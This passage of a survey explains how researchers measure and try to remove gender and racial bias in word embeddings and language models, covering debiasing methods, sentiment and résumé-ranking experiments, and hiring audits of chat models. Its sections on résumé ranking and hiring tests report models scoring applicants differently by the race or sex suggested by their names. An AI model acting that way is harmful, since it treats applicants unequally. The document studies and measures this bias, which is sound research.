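A harder objection is that some of these words belong together for reasons other than prejudice. The most female words in Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test include "bra", "mums" and "breastfeeding", and the most male include "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". "Rookie" would lie near "training camp" even in unprejudiced text, because both are about sport. A program that correctly sorts these words as male or female may be separating sport from clothing and motherhood.

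Ravfogel and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the neighbour measure. If words for science and technology originally leaned male, "chemist" will still count as male by this measure after debiasing, because it remains near those words. Debiasing should not move "chemist" away from "physicist", so a neighbour correlation of zero is not a sensible target.

Gonen and Goldberg are more interested in what a program could do with the words than in why they lie close together. They dismiss analogies and closeness to "she" as "party tricks". In their example, a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions, which favoured men, without including anyone's sex in the data. The program can still learn to give higher scores to words that are common in men's résumés, and then to similar words that were not in its training data. The effect on a rejected applicant is the same whether the words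 are similar because of a stereotype or because of a shared subject.

The 92.5% accuracy in recovering gender is a good reason to distrust the label "gender-neutral", but it does not measure prejudice. It reflects both stereotypes and ordinary topics, and the experiment cannot separate their contributions. It also comes from the most gendered words in the vocabulary, where gender should be easiest to recover. The results for professions are more informative, because words like "nurse" and "surgeon" share a topic but differ in stereotype.

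Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *OSCaR*, tried to remove the stereotypes while keeping the meaning. They argue that projection can leave bias behind and can also change valid connections, such as the one between "pregnant" and "mother". Their method keeps the gender direction but makes it perpendicular to a second group of directions that the user names, such as the one for occupations, and gradually stretches the space between them. This better preserves the meaning of "pregnant", but the user has to specify which concepts should be unrelated to gender.

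### Double-Hard Debias

Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency was distorting the gender direction. To test this, they trained GloVe on a billion words of text, then retrained it after duplicating sentences containing "boy". The length of the boy–girl difference vector changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman, and its direction also shifted more than the other pairs' directions did. The meaning of "boy" had not changed, so a gender direction built from such pairs partly reflects how common the words are.

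Double-Hard Debias first removes a direction linked to word frequency, then applies hard debiasing. To find that direction, the program calculates the principal components of the word vectors. For each one, it removes that component, runs hard debiasing and clusters 500 male and 500 female words. It selects the component whose removal gives the lowest clustering accuracy, which was the second for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

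The table gives the clustering accuracy for the most gendered words of each sex:

| Vectors | 100 of each | 500 of each | 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | 59.0% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| GloVe, Double-Hard | 51.5% | 55.5% | 59.5% |
| word2vec | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| word2vec, hard-debiased | 79.5% | 74.3% | 79.8% |
| word2vec, Double-Hard | 71.0% | 52.3% | 56.7% |

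The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the program chose the direction by minimising the same score. On the WEAT for careers and families, the extra step lowered the effect size only from 1.55 to 1.53 in GloVe and from 1.80 to 1.73 in word2vec. The method comes with no guarantee. It made the vectors only slightly less useful, with accuracy on Google's analogy questions falling from 70.8% to 70.4%.

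In the table, Gonen and Goldberg got 92.5% on the clustering test for hard-debiased word2vec with 500 words of each sex, while Wang and colleagues got 74.3%. Wang and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length one before debiasing, which may explain some of the gap. K-means also tends to divide vectors by their largest difference, so a low score can mean that the words now differ more in some other respect, even though their gender can still be detected from the vectors.

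### Repeated projection

Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the hand-picked pairs with directions that a program learns. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict each word's former gender from its vector.
2. Remove from every vector the direction that the classifier used, by the same subtraction as in hard debiasing.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

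Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so later rounds never restore what earlier rounds removed. None of the classifiers found along the way can succeed on the finished vectors, but the user has to check whether another linear classifier could.

The researchers took 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words from GloVe and ran 35 rounds. Ten learned directions already did far better than the ten hand-picked ones, cutting a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%. After all 35 rounds, the results were:

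| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Match between k-means clusters and gender (0 to 100%) | 100% | 0.31% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings (SimLex) | 0.373 | 0.489 |

None of the three WEATs that used names was still significant. But a small neural network trained on the same vectors recovered gender 85.0% of the time, and the neighbour correlation had fallen only modestly. Someone who ran only the clustering test would have concluded that the vectors no longer contained gender information.

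Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, questioned whether so many rounds were necessary. They subtracted the average male vector from the average female vector and removed that one direction. This protected about as well against linear classifiers as the 35 rounds and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

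Repeated projection still did better on the WEAT, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed. Haghighatkhah and her co-authors therefore doubt that the later rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

### Equal averages and LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) explained mathematically why a single projection succeeds. They proved that training a linear classifier to distinguish two groups of vectors is useless if and only if the groups have the same average vector.

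If two groups of words have the same average vector, a linear classifier can't achieve a lower loss than it would by giving every word the same score. The classifier gives each word a score, b + w · x, and training minimises a loss that grows as the scores get worse. The usual loss functions are convex, meaning that they curve upwards, so the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. That average score is b + w · (the group's average vector), which is the same for both groups if their average vectors are the same. Giving every word that score would therefore do at least as well. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, a classifier can lower its loss by using the difference.

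Many transformations make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the vectors least, by their average squared distance from the originals. For two groups, the formula is

x′ = x − [δ · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δ · Σ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the average of all the vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix, the table that whitening also uses. Ordinary projection subtracts a multiple of δ as well, but it ignores how the vectors are spread when deciding how much to subtract.

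Suppose δ is (1, 1), and the two numbers in each vector are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Ordinary projection and LEACE remove the same group difference, but projection changes the vectors by an average squared distance of 2.5, and LEACE by only 1.6.

When there are more than two groups, LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than repeated projection. Belrose and her co-authors removed information about 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from vectors in BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of repeated projection removed 360, and a linear classifier could still identify the part of speech better than by guessing.

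LEACE needs no training rounds, but its exact guarantee holds only for the vectors used to calculate δ and Σ. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026), He, Li and colleagues tested it on photographs of faces, removing attributes such as high cheekbones from the vectors of four image models. They then measured the chance that a linear classifier would score a randomly chosen image with the attribute higher than one without it, so 0.5 means guessing. The result was exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit LEACE and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new ones.

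### A conflict between erasing gender and keeping meaning

He and colleagues also proved a theorem relevant to the dispute about shared meaning. They were studying medical images, but the algebra applies equally to words.

Suppose that 80% of the words that leaned female before debiasing concern care, compared with 20% of those that leaned male. Suppose also that one number in each word's vector is 1 if the word concerns care and 0 if it doesn't. That number averages 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, so a linear classifier can use it to guess which way a word leaned, even though it represents only care.

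An eraser has to make the averages equal. It can flatten the number completely, in which case the vectors lose the distinction between care and everything else. Or it can lower the number by 0.6 for female words only:

| | Female words | Male words |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.4 | 1 |
| Other | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The averages now match, and care words still stand out within each group. But among the care words alone, a classifier can now use this number to separate the female words from the male ones perfectly, which it could not do before. The theorem by He and her colleagues applies to any such case. If a meaning is associated with gender, no erasure can keep a linear trace of that meaning and also prevent linear classifiers from detecting gender both overall and within each category.

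The trade-off between removing gender and keeping correlated meaning is therefore not specific to one algorithm. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed part of this problem in 2020, warning that gender might be impossible to predict across a whole collection of biographies but still predictable among those of nurses. A version of LEACE by He and colleagues equalises averages within each category, which preserves the correlated meaning but lets anyone who knows the category guess the attribute from it.

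### What non-linear classifiers can still find

Two groups of word vectors can have the same average and still be perfectly distinguishable. Suppose two female words have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two male words have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and training a linear classifier on them does not help tell the groups apart. But multiplying the two numbers in each vector gives 1 for the female words and −1 for the male words. A neural network can learn such a rule from examples.

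(A straight line that isolates (1, 1) would label three of the four words correctly. The guarantee concerns the loss that training minimises, so it does not rule out every line that someone might draw.)

Real vectors contain many such patterns. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) applied LEACE to GloVe vectors and then trained a non-linear classifier to recover each word's former gender. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 100% before erasure. By this test, LEACE removed almost none of the gender information, even though it has the strongest guarantee against linear classifiers. Accuracy was lower after repeated projection, at 85.0%. This may be because LEACE is designed to change the vectors so little, but the two studies also used different classifiers and word samples.

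The choice of non-linear classifier also matters. Ravfogel's group tried a support vector machine with a radial kernel, the type that Gonen and Goldberg had used, and it did no better than guessing. The neural network recovered gender from the same vectors 85.0% of the time. A failed attempt to recover gender is therefore weak evidence that the gender information is gone, since the classifier may simply be unsuited to the pattern.

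### Non-linear erasure in 2025 and 2026

To defeat every classifier, an eraser has to make the two groups' whole distributions match, including the averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar words are within each group with how similar they are across groups:

MMD² = (average similarity within the female group) + (average similarity within the male group) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

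The similarity of two vectors here falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. With the right similarity function, comparing two distributions gives zero only if they are identical.

In the example with four words, let the similarity be e^(−d²/4), where d is the distance. Counting each word's similarity to itself, the average similarity is 0.57 within each group and 0.37 between the groups. The discrepancy is 0.40, even though the two groups have the same average vector. Dropping the second number from every vector reduces the discrepancy to zero, because both groups then consist of a 1 and a −1. It also removes any other information the second number recorded.

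Their program looks for the projection that brings the discrepancy closest to zero, and the user decides how many dimensions to keep. In their tests on GloVe, non-linear methods reduced the accuracy of recovering gender to about 53%, but the vectors lost more of their original neighbours and agreed less with human similarity ratings than they did after LEACE. This is the most relevant of the recent evaluations, because most others use vectors for whole texts or images instead of single words.

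In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that earlier non-linear methods also often leave information about the attribute in the vectors. Some protect against only one family of classifiers. Others train an eraser against an adversary. This is difficult to do well, and a suitable classifier can still recover part of the attribute. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of neural networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and the attribute, while trying to keep the information needed for a chosen task. It preserved more of that information when the original vectors came from a more capable language model.

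By October 2026, results on one standard collection were close to guessing. *Bias in Bios* consists of short biographies labelled by sex and profession, and always answering with the more common sex would be right 53.7% of the time. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives these results for three kinds of classifier trained on erased vectors:

| Classifier | Recovering sex | Predicting profession |
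|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% | 73.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 74.8% |

Trying three kinds of classifier improves on the earlier practice of trying one, but it doesn't prove that the bias was removed, since a fourth kind might still detect it.

Belrose and her co-authors conjecture that no method can stop every non-linear classifier from detecting gender without damaging the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, gender could be hidden in the vectors like an encrypted message, and removing it would require breaking the code. This is unlikely in word vectors. But the measures of dependence used by Obliviator and similar methods guarantee complete erasure only when they are exactly zero for the whole population of vectors, and a program working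 from a finite sample can only get close.

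## Whether biased vectors make applications biased

A word vector affects people only when a program uses it, for instance to rank résumés or delete comments. Most such programs also learn from their own data, so they may ignore a stereotype in the vectors, strengthen it or add a new one. In 2017, researchers began testing how stereotypes in vectors affect these programs, and their results depend heavily on the task.

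### A sentiment classifier made from standard parts

A sentiment classifier estimates whether a text is positive or negative. Robyn Speer built one in July 2017 for a tutorial called *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. Some readers objected that nobody builds software this way, and Speer replied the next month in ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*. (ConceptNet is a database of everyday knowledge that Speer works on.)

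Speer made the most ordinary choice at every step:

1. Download GloVe vectors trained on web text, with 300 numbers per word.
2. Download a published list of positive and negative words.
3. Train a classifier on 90% of those words to tell positive from negative using only their vectors.
4. Score a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

The classifier was right about 95% of the words that Speer had held back. Scores above zero are positive. These sentences differ in a single word:

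| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The route from vector to score is short enough to write down. The classifier gives a word with vector w the score

a + u · w

where the number a and the vector u come from training. Two names therefore differ by u · (w₁ − w₂), which is how far apart they lie along the line from negative to positive words. Each sentence about a name averages four words, so "Emily" and "Shaniqua" themselves are about 10.8 points apart. That is roughly the gap between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0).

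Speer had first noticed the problem in restaurant reviews, where a similar program ranked Mexican restaurants lower although neither the star ratings nor the reviews justified this. Speer attributed the lower rankings to how often web pages about immigration use "Mexican" near "illegal".

To measure the effect, Speer scored 153 first names in four groups: typically white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. The group accounted for 21% of the variation in the scores. Speer then repeated the test with other vectors, using the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. Lower is better:

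| Vectors | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-statistic for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec (Google News) | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Numberbatch, Speer's own embedding, is trained with a version of hard debiasing extended to ethnicity and religion. Speer concluded that accuracy and fairness do not trade off. The table shows that less biased vectors can be more accurate, but Numberbatch also draws on ConceptNet's database, so the comparison can't show how much of either improvement came from debiasing. The differences between names also remained statistically significant (p = 0.012).

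Speer answered the sceptics with the example of Perspective, a service from an offshoot of Google that rates how "toxic" a comment is. It rated "Hello, my name is Emily" 4% likely to seem toxic and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" 21%. In April 2018 Speer corrected the post to say that Perspective was not built on word2vec. Its developers blamed the scores on how the system handled words missing from its vocabulary. The missing words included names such as "DeShawn" but none of the typical white names. Perspective is therefore an example of a biased application, but its bias did not come from word2vec.

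### The search engine of 2016

Speer ran a program and published the scores, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues described the search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's only as a thought experiment. They chose this example because word vectors would also improve such an engine, for instance by connecting "graduate research assistant" with "phd student".

Their example is still plausible because the 127 pages in it are nearly identical, a reason that doesn't apply to Speer's classifier. A name is one word among hundreds on a web page, so it should barely change the page's score, but when scores are nearly tied, a tiny difference decides the order. Eight years later, researchers tried almost the same experiment with résumés.

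### Classifying biographies

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested whether hard debiasing, a method Bolukbasi had helped to invent, makes an application fairer. Their application was a neural network that predicted which of 28 occupations a person had from a short biography. They used the 397,340 web biographies in *Bias in Bios*. The network read each biography forwards and backwards and learned which words to give most weight. Each word was represented by a GloVe vector of 100 numbers, which stayed fixed during training.

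They measured fairness by the true positive gap. If the program recognises 90% of the male surgeons as surgeons and 80% of the female ones, the gap for surgeons is 0.10. They averaged the gaps over all the occupations. Afterwards they trained a second classifier to guess the person's sex from the numbers in the network's last layer:

| Input to the network | Accuracy on occupations | Average gap | Accuracy of guessing sex |
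|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Ordinary GloVe, with "he", "she" and similar words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe, with no words exempt | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the gap 31% larger. Prost and colleagues trace this to the words the method exempts. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in ordinary GloVe each of them leans slightly towards one sex. These leanings mostly have nothing to do with the person described, so they add noise that masks the pronouns.

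An invented 60-word biography shows the effect. Three of the words are pronouns, each with a gender component of 0.3 for a woman or −0.3 for a man. Together they shift the text's average gender component by 3 × 0.3/60 = 0.015 up or down. If the neutral words shift the average by anything from −0.03 to 0.03, depending on the subject, nobody could reliably tell the person's sex from it. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' gender components to zero. The average is then exactly 0.015 or −0.015, which gives the network a clear signal of sex that it can connect with occupations.

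In the version with no exemptions, "he" and "she" end up with the same vector, so the signal disappears. That version reduced the gap by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. Sex could still be guessed more accurately than by always naming the more common sex, which would be right about 54% of the time.

The explanation fits most but not all of the results. The researchers also removed the gender direction from every word without equalising the pairs. This left no clean signal of the kind just described, because no word had any component along that direction, but the gap still rose to 0.103. They suggest that "he" and "she" still differ in other ways that the network can use. Equalising the pairs without removing the direction lowered the gap to 0.080. The paper also gives only one figure for each set of vectors and does not estimate how much the gap varies between training runs,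 so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The finding raises doubts about the 2016 advice to use debiased vectors wherever possible. These vectors were less stereotyped than ordinary GloVe by the 2016 tests, but an application built on them treated men and women less equally.

### Association scores and two applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues asked the question more generally in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). By then, researchers commonly used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to measure progress, assuming that methods that lowered the score would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this assumption.

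Measuring a correlation requires many embeddings with different amounts of bias, so the researchers made some more biased and others less biased. One technique was to delete sentences from the training text, removing some like "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken the stereotype or some like "He was a talented housekeeper" to strengthen it. The other was to alter finished vectors by pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart or pulling them together. They did this with skip-gram word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling.

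Each embedding then went into two kinds of program, hundreds of trained models in all. The first works out whom a pronoun refers to. It was tested on WinoBias, which pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" with versions that have the opposite pronoun. Its bias is the difference in performance between sentences that follow a stereotype and sentences that go against it. The second detects hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and its bias is the difference in performance between groups of targets, such as men and women.

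If WEAT predicted bias in applications, every combination should have shown a clear positive correlation. These are the results when all the altered embeddings are taken together:

| Program | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, English | Moderate positive correlation | None |
| Hate speech against women or men, English | None | None |
| Hate speech against women, Spanish | No positive correlation | Negative for precision |
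| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | Negative for precision | None |

(Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are hate speech. Recall is the share of the hate speech that the program flags.)

Even the unaltered embeddings behaved inconsistently. With fastText, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, but with word2vec trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower for hate speech against men. For English recall, the correlation with WEAT was positive when the researchers altered the vectors and negative when they altered the text.

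They advise engineers to test the application itself, and consider WEAT useful for describing human texts. They left out hard debiasing because it leaves a word's neighbours largely in place, and they expected it to lower WEAT scores without changing how applications behave.

### Whether the test and the task concern the same words

A correlation might be missing for a simpler reason, which is that the two tests cover different words. The WEATs in that study compared career, mathematics and science words with family and arts words, while WinoBias uses occupations such as physician and secretary. Someone could remove every association between men and algebra without changing the vector for "secretary".

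Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the applications' own test data. For WinoBias, they compared its stereotypically male and female occupations with "he", "him", "she" and "her". They made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and used the same two kinds of program, in English only. The table gives the range of rank correlations over both types of embedding and all measures of performance:

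| Bias in the application | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the standard words |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and occupations | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, by sex of target | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, by white or Black dialect | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For pronouns, the earlier negative result now seems to have come from a mismatch of words. But the new test favored finding a large effect, because Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings with expanded versions of the same lists they used for the test. They therefore moved exactly the words that mattered, and moved them a long way. Their results are good evidence that changing the vectors for "physician" and "secretary" changes what the program does, but weaker evidence that WEAT could be used to pick the fairer of two ordinary downloaded embeddings.

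Matching the words helped little with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suspect that the task is too different. The WinoBias task, choosing which of two occupations goes with a pronoun, is close to what WEAT measures. But a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a detector has to use the rest of the sentence.

The formula for Speer's classifier helps to explain both outcomes. The difference in score between two words is u · (w₁ − w₂), and the application learns u from its own examples. Suppose that male and female words differ by (0.2, 0). A program with u = (5, 1) scores them 1.0 apart, and a program with u = (0, 5) gives them the same score. The vectors, and therefore the WEAT result, are identical in the two cases. In sentiment analysis, u happens to run from unpleasant to pleasant words, which is also the comparison that WEAT makes for Black and white names.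 Most tasks have no such coincidence. (Neural networks are not linear, but they too learn which differences between vectors to use.)

The application's own training data can also add a stereotype that the vectors lack. When Katô and Miyao's matched WEAT score was zero, the pronoun program still scored about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn against using WEAT instead of testing the application, even for the task where the correlation was strongest.

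### Vectors that depend on the sentence

Most current language software computes a new vector for a word every time it appears, using the words around it. In principle this could solve Mary's problem, because her name would get a different vector on a page about computer science than on a page about weddings.

Klein and colleagues tested whether context overrides a stereotype in their Dutch BERT model. They gave it sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and measured where the word for "plumber" fell along a gender direction. It often stayed on the male side despite the female pronoun. The vectors matched the pronoun's gender far more often when the occupation fitted the stereotype. This was a research model, trained from scratch and tested on very short sentences, so larger models given a whole page of text may do better.

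### Ranking résumés

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, ran an experiment close to the 2016 search example. They used three text-embedding models, which turn a whole document into one vector, and ranked résumés by their cosine similarity to a job description. All three models are versions of Mistral-7B, an open language model, trained further for tasks such as search.

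They took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executives to secondary school teachers. They headed each résumé with one of 120 first names and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. They checked whether the highest-ranked résumés were spread evenly across racial and gender groups. After more than three million comparisons, white names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and female names in 11.1%. In some comparisons, résumés with Black men's names were at a disadvantage every time.

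These percentages are shares of tests, so 85.1% means that white names came out ahead in most of them. It doesn't show how many more white names reached the shortlist.

The name could matter this much partly because the other differences were small. A résumé from the right occupation was on average only 0.044 closer to the job description than one from a different occupation. Shortening the résumés, which made the name a larger share of the text, increased the number of biased results by 22.2%.

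Name frequency complicates the result about race, as it did for WEAT in American tweets. In one set, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names about 5.5 times as common as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. Changing how they matched the frequencies could reverse which race had the advantage in most tests. Some of the effect may therefore come from the names' rarity rather than from anything people have written about Black applicants. An applicant with a rare name who misses the shortlist is harmed either way, but the cause matters to engineers because removing racial associations would not help a model that marks down unfamiliar names.

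This was a simulation, and it is hard to say how closely commercial products resemble it because most are closed to outsiders. Wilson and Caliskan knew of no external audit of these products for racial or gender bias.

### Association tests for chat models

Outsiders can't run a WEAT on most commercial chat models because the companies don't release the vectors. The vectors might also be a poor guide to the models' behaviour, since the models go through further training to avoid offensive answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore used prompts to test for associations. They gave the model a list of words such as "wedding" and "management" and asked it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each.

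*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the score as

share of the first category paired as the stereotype predicts + the same share for the second category − 1

Random answers score 0 on average, and perfectly stereotyped answers score 1. In one of Bai's examples, GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five of seven science subjects and "girl" after five of seven humanities, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1.

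Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found the expected association for 19 of them. GPT-4, one of those models, had looked almost unbiased on standard tests, where it correctly replied to 98% of ambiguous questions that it lacked the information to answer. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) similarly found that models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

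To test whether the bias extended from word lists to decisions, Bai's group wrote matching decision tasks. In one, for example, the model had to assign Julia and Ben to lead two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. The model's choices followed stereotypes more often than chance, though less strongly than its word lists did.

An earlier version, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that the word lists predicted the decisions better than a measure based on embeddings did. But this result comes from prompts that each contained both tasks. A model that has written "Julia" after "wedding" may stay consistent with that answer when it assigns the workshops, which would inflate the correlation.

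Both tests also force a choice between two people, and GPT-4 was less biased when the question did not involve a comparison. Employers do compare applicants, so such questions are realistic, but they are also the most likely to bring out a stereotype. The models are old by now, since the main tests ran from March to May 2024. The 2026 paper on reasoning reports that letting a model reason before it answers reduces such bias selectively.

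### Hiring tests in 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 chat models about one applicant at a time. The model saw a real job advertisement and an invented applicant, and answered yes or no to a telephone interview. The applicants came in pairs that differed only in name, with 24,024 pairs per model for race and twice as many for sex. Some of the names come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, whose names also appear in the WEAT. This table gives differences in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points:

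| Model | White minus Black names | Male minus female names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white and male names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and none of the 12 that the researchers also tested for sex bias significantly favoured men. The largest differences favoured Black names, by 3.01 points in a small Llama model, and women, by 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. For comparison, American employers in a large field experiment favoured white names by 1.6 points.

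Gao and colleagues attribute the change to the training that companies give a model after it has learned from text. They did not test this, and only one of their models dates from 2023. If they are right, the models may still have learned the associations that WEAT finds in web text, but later training keeps them from determining the answer or overcorrects for them. The audit can't rule out bias when a model ranks several applicants together, which is closer to what Bai's group tested.

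Comparing groups of names can miss an effect that all the groups share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a résumé with no name to the comparison. One Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a name, whether male or female, and a Claude model rated a well-qualified applicant higher when it had either.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, used WEAT and a hiring task side by side. The two researchers, who work for the Japanese company Recruit, wrote 20 job advertisements in "agentic" language, such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 in "communal" language, such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six small open chat models then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate labelled male or female:

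| Candidate | Agentic advertisements | Communal advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Male | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The researchers describe this as a penalty for women in agentic jobs, because women's drop from 7.53 to 6.72 is significant and men's drop is not. But women scored only 0.13 below men for agentic jobs. Most of the difference comes from the communal jobs, which the models recommended more strongly to women, and this still steers women and men towards different work.

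For the WEAT, Kitahara and Yamaguchi replaced the target words with whole advertisements or their titles, and compared them with Caliskan's lists of male and female words. In the Gemma and Qwen3 embedding models, agentic advertisements were closer to the male words, with large effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45. However, the researchers had chosen the agentic wording, and titles such as "Regional Director", because earlier work linked them with men. The recommendations also came from chat models rather than these embedding models, so the researchers call the result indirect evidence.

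Their own figures show that the two measures can be only loosely connected. The titles alone had effect sizes of 1.42 in Gemma and 1.45 in Qwen3, yet when the chat models saw only the title, the type of job did not significantly affect either sex's scores. When the models saw only the description, women again scored higher for communal jobs, by 0.69 points, although descriptions had a smaller effect size in Gemma, 1.01.
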